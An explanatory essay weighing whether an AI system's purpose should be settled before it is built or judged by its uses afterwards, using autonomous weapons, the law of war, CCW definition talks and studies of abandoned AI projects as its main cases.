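# Deciding What AI Is For Before Building It, and the Case Against Fully Autonomous Weapons

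## Background: AI systems, autonomous weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and destroy radars. Better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) now make it practical to use such weapons against many more kinds of target, including people. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners disagree over whether to ban these weapons, regulate them or leave them to the existing law of war.

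That dispute is part of a wider one about AI. Some advocates think people should decide what an AI system is for, and how they will use it, before building it. Others think useful rules can come only once a system exists and people can see what it does. The disagreement is sharpest over weapons, because nobody can undo a mistaken killing. Both sides argue about a system's purpose, meaning its task and the end that task serves, and about its procedure, meaning the rules for who may start it, what it may decide alone, what checks apply and when it must stop.

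### The life of an AI system

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Suppose a parcel company wants a program for its sorting depot that can tell a cardboard box from a padded envelope. Engineers give the program thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing out the rules, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A program that learns to sort pictures into categories this way is called an image classifier.

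The work starts with choosing the problem. The company decides that the machine should sort parcels by shape onto four belts, so that deliveries are faster and fewer parcels are misrouted. Changing course is easiest at this stage because nothing has been built, and the company can still decide not to use a machine. Some developers deliberately leave the purpose open by building a general-purpose model, which is an AI model trained without one fixed task that others then adapt to many uses.

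Next, staff collect data by photographing parcels on the belt and giving each picture a label from a list. The finished system can report only labels on that list. If the list contains only boxes, envelopes, tubes and sacks, the system will label a cat carrier as one of those four.

During training, the algorithm works to lower a running score of the classifier's mistakes, which engineers call the loss. They choose how heavily each kind of mistake counts, based on their judgment of what the classifier is for. If dropping a fragile parcel down the steep chute is much worse than sending a sturdy one the slow way round, they can make the first mistake count ten times as much.

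Engineers then measure the classifier's error rates on pictures they held back from training. The company can judge whether those rates are good enough only if it knows what the classifier is for.

Most of the procedure takes shape during deployment. The classifier produces a score for each category, perhaps 0.93 for "box" and 0.05 for "sack". Somebody has to set the score below which a parcel goes to a human sorter, and decide who may start the line and what should halt it. Later, shippers adopt new packaging, cameras get dirty, and the company retrains the classifier on new pictures. After each change, the old test results describe the system a little less well.

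Suppose an armed force obtains the same classifier. Much of what it has learned, such as how to pick out edges, surfaces and outlines in poor light, works as well on vehicles as on parcels. Military engineers keep that part, replace the last layer, which names the categories, and continue training on aerial pictures labelled "tank", "artillery" and "truck". This routine process, called fine-tuning, barely changes most of the numbers inside the program, even though the program now has a completely different purpose.

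Design choices made for the depot have different consequences in a weapon. If the classifier has no label for ambulances, it labels an ambulance as a truck. Error rates also have to be judged differently, as some invented figures show. If 1,000 vehicles cross an area in a day and ten of them are military, a classifier that recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every hundred civilian vehicles is right about roughly 989 of the 1,000. That would be accurate enough for most depots, where a mistake means a second trip along the belt. But the classifier flags about ten civilian vehicles and only nine military ones, so a weapon that fired at every flagged vehicle would hit more civilian vehicles than military ones.

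*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, proposes one set of limits on autonomous weapons. The limits restrict the types of target and how long and where a weapon may operate, and they require that no civilians be present and that a human supervisor be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. Commanders could set these limits at deployment, but a supervisor can stop a weapon only if it was designed to accept the order, so the limits depend partly on design choices made much earlier.

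Military rules already cover several of these stages. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to retest a weapon after any change, to confirm that its critical safety features still worked, and required senior officials to approve certain weapons before development as well as before use. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep provisions in a draft international text that would require them to test autonomous weapons in realistic and variable conditions. The ICRC considers weapons that keep learning after activation likely to be unlawful, because they can change during an attack, when nobody can test them.

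### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do and need not resemble humanoid robots. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals. A computer or a simpler mechanism compares the readings with a stored "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack, and triggers a strike if they match. "Selecting" a target therefore means finding a match. The process need not involve AI. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a mine explodes when someone or something sets off its sensor. With all these weapons, the user does not know exactly who or what they will strike, or when and where.

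A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as its pilot picks each target and fires, even if software keeps the aircraft level, plots its route or holds the camera on a moving car. A weapon that steers itself for the final stretch can also fall outside it. Ukraine's defence ministry has described interceptor drones that chase and hit incoming attack drones on their own after an operator has chosen the target and given the order, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

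A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. For example, software with no weapon attached might combine satellite pictures with intercepted calls to produce a list of buildings for an officer to consider. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons. Whether governments should regulate the two together remains open. A report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that their similarities and differences could justify several approaches.

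The depot's classifier could draw boxes around vehicles on a pilot's screen, rank vehicles in a list for a staff officer, or feed its output straight to a warhead. The same classifier could be used in all three arrangements, but only the last is an autonomous weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe human involvement by a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches each position to a category in American policy.

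When a weapon system has a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of a piloted armed drone, for example, studies the video, chooses a target and releases the missile. US policy calls such systems semi-autonomous, a category that includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has already chosen.

In a human-on-the-loop system, a person can only watch and stop attacks. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for fast incoming objects, determines which are threats, aims and fires, while a sailor can order it to stop. It is designed this way because of the speed of the missiles it defends against. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, and the gun reaches less than two kilometres,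 so a crew that had to approve each burst would have under seven seconds to do it.

When a human is out of the loop, no person chooses the weapon's particular target, supervises the weapon or can stop it in time. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles over an area and carries its own warhead), comes close to this. Its crew launches it towards a region where they expect enemy air defences. It circles, listens for radar emissions that match its stored profile, and dives onto the source, without anyone picking the particular radar. A fully autonomous weapon is one that operates with a human out of the loop, though some writers use the phrase for any autonomous weapon.

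These positions describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. A Phalanx crew, for example, can leave automatic mode off. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that the navy's Aegis system and the army's Patriot missile batteries can fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, but only under defined conditions. The labels also have no settled legal meaning. Outlook India sensibly notes that real control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can intervene before the strike.

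### Why states have struggled to define these weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that international bodies had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus, according to the United Nations (2026). The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons, combined with other technology, that can recognise, choose and use force against a target without a human operator intervening. All 128 parties to the treaty accepted the basic elements of a definition, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). This is a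 working description for a future instrument, and states have not settled whether that instrument will be binding. National definitions remain in force alongside it.

Agreement took so long mainly because the definition determines which weapons a rule will cover. A wide definition includes the Phalanx and the Patriot, which their owners do not intend to give up, while a very narrow one may cover no existing weapon. France has reserved the term for a system that can change its own rules of operation, and Britain for one that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. A government with a definition like these could support a ban without losing any weapons. The CCW also works by consensus, so any state can block wording it dislikes.

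Existing definitions of autonomous weapons disagree even about ordinary hardware such as mines, which the ICRC includes and the US directive excludes. The current US definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so "autonomous" in US policy does not mean "unsupervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this change matters less than it seems to because, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes, the directive defines an operator as a person.

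A harder problem is how specific a person's choice must be before it counts as choosing the target. US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. Under the policy, it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks. Something similar may have happened in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. The New York Times reported that operators had directed the drone to the station and that software on board then chose the exact point of attack, apparently propane tanks. That account relies on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined the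 wreckage. Whether a person or the software selected the target depends on whether the target was the station or the propane tanks.

What counts as a "weapon" is also in doubt. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the chain of software that carries an attack from detection to strike should itself count as a weapon system, which would include much of what is now considered decision support. The American definition may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year.

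### The three rules of attack

The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, already covers autonomous weapons, however states define them. Three of its rules come up in almost every argument about these weapons.

Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military targets. They may not attack civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Some objects are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Others become targets through their use and can stop being targets just as quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers.

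Under the rule of proportionality, commanders must not attack even a lawful target if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The rule does not forbid all civilian deaths, and it sets no fixed ratio of harm to advantage. The same expected harm to a neighbouring block of flats might be lawful in a strike on a major headquarters and unlawful in a strike on a single parked lorry. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not by how the attack turned out.

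The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, give a warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack bind people, who must make their decisions earlier when they use an autonomous weapon. In the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a commander activating the weapon must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it runs. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins, which affects how long the commander must keep checking that it is lawful.

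### How the debate began

The US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons on 21 November 2012. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, and later that year the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss the subject. Informal expert meetings began in Geneva in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts replaced them in 2017. States renewed the group's mandate in November 2026, and it now runs through 2028.

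## The case for deciding an AI system's purpose before it is built

People who want an AI system's purpose settled first think that, before anyone collects data or trains a model, a team should ask whether a machine should do the job at all, and that "no" should be a possible answer. Some also think certain jobs should never go to a machine, however good it becomes.

### Weizenbaum's claim

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to this view through one of his programs. Between 1964 and 1966 he wrote ELIZA, which held typed conversations in English by following a script. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who draws patients out by repeating their statements back to them. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here," the program replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here."

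Weizenbaum meant this as a parody, but practising psychiatrists proposed using the program to treat several hundred patients an hour automatically. His secretary, who had watched him write it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (introduction reprinted in Computers and People, 1976), he concluded that computers ought not to do certain tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". Therapy was his leading example. He thought a therapist helps by sharing in the patient's troubles and recognising them through empathy, so a program that produced all the right sentences would still not be doing a therapist's job.

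Weizenbaum argued that some tasks belong to people. He also believed that computers could not imitate people in every respect, so his argument is easy to mistake for a prediction about what machines cannot do. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, read the book as claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans, which Weizenbaum (1976) called a misreading. Unlike an argument from inability, the argument that a task belongs to people does not get weaker as models improve, but it has to explain which tasks belong to people and why.

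That account was the weak part of the book. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) quoted Weizenbaum's two tests. Researchers should give up work that amounts to an attack on life, or that would put a machine where people owe one another respect, understanding and love. They should also renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Buchanan answered that almost any interesting research on energy, transport or communication would fail the second test. He also disliked Weizenbaum's appeal to an "inner voice", because nobody can inspect another person's conscience and the public needs reasons. He preferred to continue the research and write programs that could explain their reasoning, so that a competent manager could understand and override them.

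Weizenbaum used speech recognition as his example of an application to avoid. According to a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, he thought such a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, and that a navy might use it to steer ships and others might use it to monitor telephones. He was wrong about the cost, since people who cannot type now dictate to ordinary phones. His worry about monitoring has proved much more accurate. Anyone who decides what a system is for before building it has to forecast, and his forecast was only partly right.

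### When not to build

Later writers replaced the inner voice with questions a design team could answer. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Eric Baumer and Six Silberman suggested that designers ask whether a simpler or non-technical approach would work as well, whether the technology might cause more trouble than the problem, and whether they were solving the real problem or only a version of it that a computer can handle. In 2020 Solon Barocas and colleagues organised a session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* at an academic conference on fairness in computing.

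*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on general-purpose models, argues in one section that engineers can choose not to build a technology, because technology is not a force like gravity. It adds that refusing differs from doing nothing, because it is a choice about where to direct money, skill and energy. The paper also concedes that AI lacks the professional codes and institutions that medicine has, which leaves refusal mostly to individuals.

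A stronger version of the argument targets whole classes of system. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) favours refusing, rather than reforming, "impossible AI", meaning systems sold for things they cannot do. It draws on Angelina Wang and colleagues, who examined models that predict a person's future so that an official can make a decision about them today, such as forecasts of whether a defendant will reoffend. They found the flaws so deep that they called the practice "presumptively illegitimate", which shifts the burden of proof to the developer but stops short of a ban.

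Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects more to AI systems without a defined scope than to AI in any particular field. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the race to build a machine that can do everything and urged researchers to work on defined tasks, for which people can write safety procedures. A program that translates medical leaflets between two languages is well scoped because its makers can list its inputs, the expected outputs and what counts as a mistake.

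### Why the order matters

The argument with the most research behind it is that the choice of problem builds in errors that later work cannot remove. A model learns to predict something a team has recorded, which is often only a stand-in for what the team cares about. Suppose a police force wants to know where crimes will happen but has records only of arrests. Engineers train the model on those records, so it learns where officers have been making arrests. More data and longer training make it better at predicting arrests, but they cannot teach it about the crimes that officers never saw.

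*Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that repairing ethical faults after training is often infeasible, and that some attempts to remove bias from a model may amplify it. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) traces many AI failures in American public agencies to the early stage when a system's purpose is decided. In child welfare, for instance, developers misunderstood what social workers do and built tools whose logic conflicted with how agencies train those workers to make decisions.

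Most of this evidence comes from researchers tracing a failed tool back to a bad decision, so it does not tell us how many unpromising proposals turned out well. The popular 85% figure also needs care because it appears in two different claims. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, blame poor problem formulation and flawed early assumptions for over 85% of failures in AI projects. Jung and colleagues report that about 85% of AI projects fail, for reasons that include high running costs and weak performance. Only the first claim would make the early choice the main cause of failure.

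Deciding early also matters because money and habit make projects harder to stop. Kawakami and colleagues observe that teams tend to leave discussion of technical limits until late, when they have invested in an idea and are reluctant to look at others. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud detection system called MiDAS for over two years before it realised that more than 90% of the system's fraud flags were false. By then the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people. Stopping a running system is harder than rejecting a proposal in a meeting, because someone has to find another way to do the work and an official usually has to admit to a mistake.

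Once a model is built, people other than those who chose its purpose can also repurpose it, as military engineers did when they retrained the parcel classifier to find tanks. Advocates treat this as a reason for caution about building. The example also counts against relying on a purpose decided in advance, because the parcel company had decided one and the engineers retrained the classifier anyway. A stated purpose binds later users only if a licence, law or contract makes it binding.

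Another reason to decide an AI system's purpose early is to give the people it would affect a say in whether it is built. Hollanek and colleagues hold that these people have a legitimate right to reject a system, and rejection is realistic only while the system is still an idea. After that, discussion tends to be about its settings. They warn against consultation for show, and want developers to pay outside participants and let them withdraw. The EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to a system's level of risk, leaves this kind of consultation voluntary.

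This argument is of limited use for weapons, because the people with the most at stake are civilians in places where the weapon may one day be used, and a defence ministry is very unlikely to invite them to a design meeting. Their interests have to be represented there through law and other people's consciences.

Finally, a system without a stated purpose is hard to test properly. The parcel company could judge its classifier's error rates only because it knew what a mistake would cost. Gebru's worry about all-purpose machines is the same problem on a larger scale. An engineer can test a bridge against the load it must carry, but a machine meant to do everything has no comparable standard to test against. Developers do test general-purpose models on long lists of sample tasks, and a hospital that adapts one to summarise discharge notes can test that use thoroughly. The argument is therefore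 strongest against the claim that a general-purpose model is safe in itself, and much weaker against a system adapted for a definite job.

### How teams ask the question

Several groups have turned these arguments into procedures for meetings. Kawakami and colleagues spent eight months working with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups, including agency leaders, developers and frontline workers. The resulting Situate AI Guidebook contains 132 questions about a proposed tool, grouped under goals and intended use, societal and legal considerations, limits of data and modelling, and governance within the organisation.

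A group talks through the guidebook's questions and decides whether to go ahead, and on what conditions, without producing a score. Participants were drawn to questions that bring out disagreement, such as whether agency staff and the families they serve mean the same thing by a "fair" decision, or agree on the problem the tool should solve. Kawakami and colleagues point out that most earlier toolkits begin after somebody has already decided to build. They could not yet report whether the guidebook changes decisions, because the agencies were still planning their pilots.

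Hollanek and colleagues wrote the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit (HEAT) for companies. In its first stage, a team must complete four tasks to justify using AI. The team defines the problem, including whether injustice helped create it, and describes how AI would help solve it. It then sets out the best existing methods, technical or otherwise, with their current performance, and explains what AI would add. Finally, it summarises past incidents and criticisms of similar systems, and explains how its plan addresses them.

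The team writes down the system's intended use only after that. The order is deliberate. The AI Act makes developers of high-risk systems document an intended use, but Hollanek and colleagues complain that the Act assumes the system will be built. HEAT also gives teams real examples of "exit doors", including a company that decided against a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The obvious weakness is that the people filling in the justification usually want to build the system, and a determined product manager can write four plausible answers.

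Governments have endorsed a similar test. In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which covers both whether to use AI and which method to use. It says the method should be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, should not violate human rights, and should suit the context and rest on rigorous science. It also says a human should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse, or may involve life and death, and that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

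On a plain reading, that rule excludes autonomous weapons that attack people. It leaves room for decision-support software, and it does not settle how much an officer must know before agreeing to a proposed target. The Recommendation does not bind states. They do have a legal duty to review new weapons, but a review considers whether a weapon would be lawful, which is a narrower question than whether a machine should do the job.

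### A proposal that ends in "no"

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that Stanford researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. A dating company could use the model for a purpose that sounds harmless, guessing from each new member's photo whom that member hopes to meet so that nobody has to answer the question at sign-up.

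HEAT requires comparing the model with the existing method, which is a question on a form. Members know the answer, can decline to give it and can change it later. At best, the model would save a few seconds. Baumer and Silberman's check for a simpler approach also favors the form.

The model also fails UNESCO's condition about rigorous science. Smith and colleagues hold that the size and shape of a person's eyes, nose and face cannot reveal sexual orientation. Any pattern the model did find would have to come from something else, perhaps how the people in the training pictures liked to dress or pose. Training it on more photographs would not fix the problem.

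The feature would also create a file of guesses about every member's sexuality. Wrong guesses would mislabel people, and correct ones may expose members who had told nobody. Smith and colleagues note that families have thrown young people out of their homes over their sexuality, and that many countries outlaw homosexuality. One question in their playbook is whether a model could harm people regardless of whether it fails or succeeds. This one plainly could, and a more accurate model would make the file more dangerous. Under the Situate guidebook's governance heading, somebody would also have to explain what the company would do if the police in such a country demanded the file, and the safest policy would be never to create it.

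So the team drops the idea after perhaps an afternoon's work, without training anything. Later testing could not have changed that decision, because the objection applies however accurate the system is.

The researchers who built the original model gave a different purpose, saying that governments were already classifying people this way and that they wanted to expose the danger. Demonstrating a danger can be a good reason to build something, but Smith and colleagues found no support for the claim about governments and fear that the work may have introduced the technique it was meant to expose. Writing a justification would at least have required the researchers to present evidence for their claim before they built the model.

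MiDAS would have been a much harder case. Catching fraudulent claims is a legitimate aim that long predates computers. People at a good early meeting would probably have approved the system on the conditions that a caseworker check each flag before the agency accused anyone and that the system be tested on old cases with known outcomes. Such a test needs a working prototype, so in cases like this the early decision can only be provisional.

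### Projects that people abandoned

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports to identify why teams decide not to build an AI system or abandon one. They sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, technical difficulties in development, law, internal organisational dynamics, and lack of resources. They then looked for real cases.

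Chappidi and Singh's main source was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database to which volunteers contribute incidents and controversies involving algorithms, and which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field recording how the system's developer or user responded, using words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They discarded 52 that did not involve AI or in which nobody had really abandoned the system. Of the remaining 91 cases, organisations dropped 77, or 85%, after deployment, 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot.

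Those figures are unreliable evidence that hardly anybody refuses early, because an incident enters the database only when something goes wrong in public or people argue about it in public. A team that decides in a meeting not to build a tool harms nobody, attracts no reporter, and has little reason to announce the decision.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose organisations refuse 300 proposals in a year and withdraw 100 systems after deployment, so early refusals make up three-quarters of the total. If one in a hundred refusals and half of the withdrawals become public, the database will contain three refusals and 50 withdrawals, and early refusals will appear to make up about 6%. The 5% figure is therefore compatible with early refusal being very rare or very common.

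To find the hidden cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 suitable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five more that respondents thought the organisation should have abandoned. Of the 12, four ended while the team was still defining the problem and two during data collection, so half ended before anyone had trained a model. Only one ended at deployment. The sample is tiny, and the respondents were volunteers who answered calls on professional networks, so the counts don't give reliable rates. They do show that early stops of the kind missing from the database occur.

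The reasons differed just as sharply between the database and the survey. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 database cases, and shortage of resources in only four. Among the 17 survey cases, ethical concerns came up in three, technical difficulties in 14 and shortage of resources in nine. Part of the gap again comes from the sources, because the database exists to collect harms and controversies, and outsiders rarely see a project's budget. Ethical and resource concerns can overlap, as they did with Alpaca, a language model from Stanford. Critics attacked it for spreading misinformation, while the university's spokesperson cited the cost of keeping it running.

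These results only partly support settling the purpose first. Refusing to build a system is clearly practical, since ordinary teams do it. But the teams in the survey mostly stopped because the data were poor, the tool did not work or the money ran short, and most respondents described no formal process for deciding. Such checks would not stop a cheap, workable tool with a bad purpose, and they would do little to restrain a well-funded armed force whose target classifier performs as intended.

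Chappidi and Singh suggest using the practical reasons to influence organisations' decisions, for instance by making them count the likely cost of lawsuits before they begin. That could work where lawsuits are likely. But projects stopped for practical reasons may resume. Several respondents expected their organisations to return to the project once they had more time or staff, and Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many database cases because the system had come back. Malta halted a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the software.

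The five projects that went ahead against a respondent's judgment show a different problem. Before development began, one respondent warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent some of those details, but the client wanted an AI product anyway. The respondent gave the warning at the stage advocates recommend but had no power to stop the work.

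## The case for deciding by use, after a system exists

Weizenbaum knew computers as well as almost anyone in 1976, but his forecast about speech recognition was only partly right. People who prefer to judge AI by its uses expect most forecasts made before a system exists to be no more accurate. They would let developers build the system, watch what people do with it, and restrict the uses that turn out badly.

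### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known argument for this position comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

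Collingridge illustrated this with the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could have changed the design and use of cars fairly easily, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

The dilemma is as much a problem for people who want to wait as for people who want to decide early. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake and undo the damage quickly and cheaply. He favoured small units over large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several technologies available. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, because they took years to build and needed specialised infrastructure.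 According to Genus and Stirling, he thought people should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. Citing the dilemma as a reason to build first and see what happens leaves out his advice to keep decisions easy to correct.

Croy found a gap in that advice. Making a system easy to correct costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. Collingridge held that such predictions were impossible early on, but Croy replied that ignorance is rarely complete, since a company planning an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than a carmaker in 1908. Many AI proposals resemble the electric car because there is past experience to learn from. An agency considering a fraud detector, for example, can study how false accusations affected people before software was involved. The effects of general-purpose models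 are harder to foresee, as the car's were in 1908.

### Models without a single purpose

One general-purpose model can summarise a patient's discharge notes and help a thief write a fraudulent email. A panel that had to approve the model's purpose before training would have to accept or refuse thousands of uses all together, most of which nobody had thought of yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists technologies with broad and weakly defined capabilities among those whose risks have been hardest to manage.

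The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to focus on later stages. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they separate inventing AI methods from building products and from people adopting those products. They argue that a better model changes little until somebody turns it into a product and organisations rearrange their work around it, which they expect to take decades. On this view, a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool knows much more about its likely effects than the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

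People also discover good uses by trying a system. If people had followed Weizenbaum's advice against speech recognition, those who cannot type would have lost a benefit he did not foresee. The policy analyst Adam Thierer generalized this point in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that governments should let people experiment by default and intervene beforehand only when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

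### Release as a test

Among AI developers, OpenAI has defended this approach most explicitly. In 2019 it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes that caution as disproportionate to what the model could do and suited to a world in which AI arrives in one sudden leap. The company now expects steady progress and practises "iterative deployment". It releases each model, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next. This also gives society time to adjust.

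There is good evidence that releasing a system reveals problems that planners miss. OpenAI reported in 2022 that misuse of its language models often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that a sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a hospital records software company, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Internal release can be useful too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a long-running model after limited use exposed failures that its earlier tests had not caught.

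Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its history and of favoring release unless someone can produce overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof. A company can learn from careful, gradual release and still be required to show beforehand that each step is reasonably safe. OpenAI's account of what it learns from release doesn't explain why critics should have to prove that a step is unsafe.

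### What refusing costs

Refusing to build a tool can protect people from harm, but it can also deprive them of something useful. People rarely know what they have missed, so they do not complain, and no incident database records the loss. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the examples of resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

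Ordinary people seem to weigh what they would lose if a use of AI were never developed. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States for *Particip-AI*. Participants read about a fictional AI much like current chatbots and a far more capable successor, listed tasks for each, and chose the task that AI would change most. They described and rated the benefits of using AI for that task, the harm if somebody misused it and the harm if it worked badly. They then rated the harms and benefits if nobody ever developed this use or a government banned it. Finally, they said whether developers should go ahead.

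About 83% said yes. Mun and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several ratings on an answer. The expected harm of not developing the use was the strongest predictor of a yes, with a coefficient of 0.27, compared with 0.16 for the expected benefits of developing it. The strongest predictor of a no was the expected benefit of not developing it, at −0.20. Both kinds of harm from developing the tool had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance.

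The study therefore supports both sides. People who imagined a world without the tool expected to waste time and go without help, but they also expected to learn skills, keep their jobs and rely more on one another. Two participants considered AI-assisted transport, and both worried that some people would find it harder to get around without it. One wanted it built so that those people would gain independence, and the other did not want it built, so that human workers would keep their jobs. Most design meetings would benefit from asking both questions.

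The 83% figure is weaker evidence because participants judged uses they had thought up themselves, which probably favoured uses they liked. They also rated the world without the tool just before giving their verdict, and Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the order of questions could have affected the answers. General attitudes to AI mattered too, as 55% of those who said no also thought that the simpler fictional AI should not exist at all, compared with 14% of all participants.

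### Resilience instead of limits

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and to leave companies mostly free to release what they build. They defend this most fully in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

Much of the argument is about enforcement. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain and which inspectors can guard. AI has no equivalent, because its core techniques are widely known, and proponents estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such limits would also burden everyone who uses AI for good reasons to stop a few attackers.

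They point to software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed people for years and is free to anyone, yet it became a standard tool of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Against biological attacks, they propose that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues similarly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She largely accepts that AI could help terrorists mount catastrophic attacks but rejects restricting access to models as the answer.

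In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue for institutional reform. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will delay the benefits, so they ask how regulators could make trials faster. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them.

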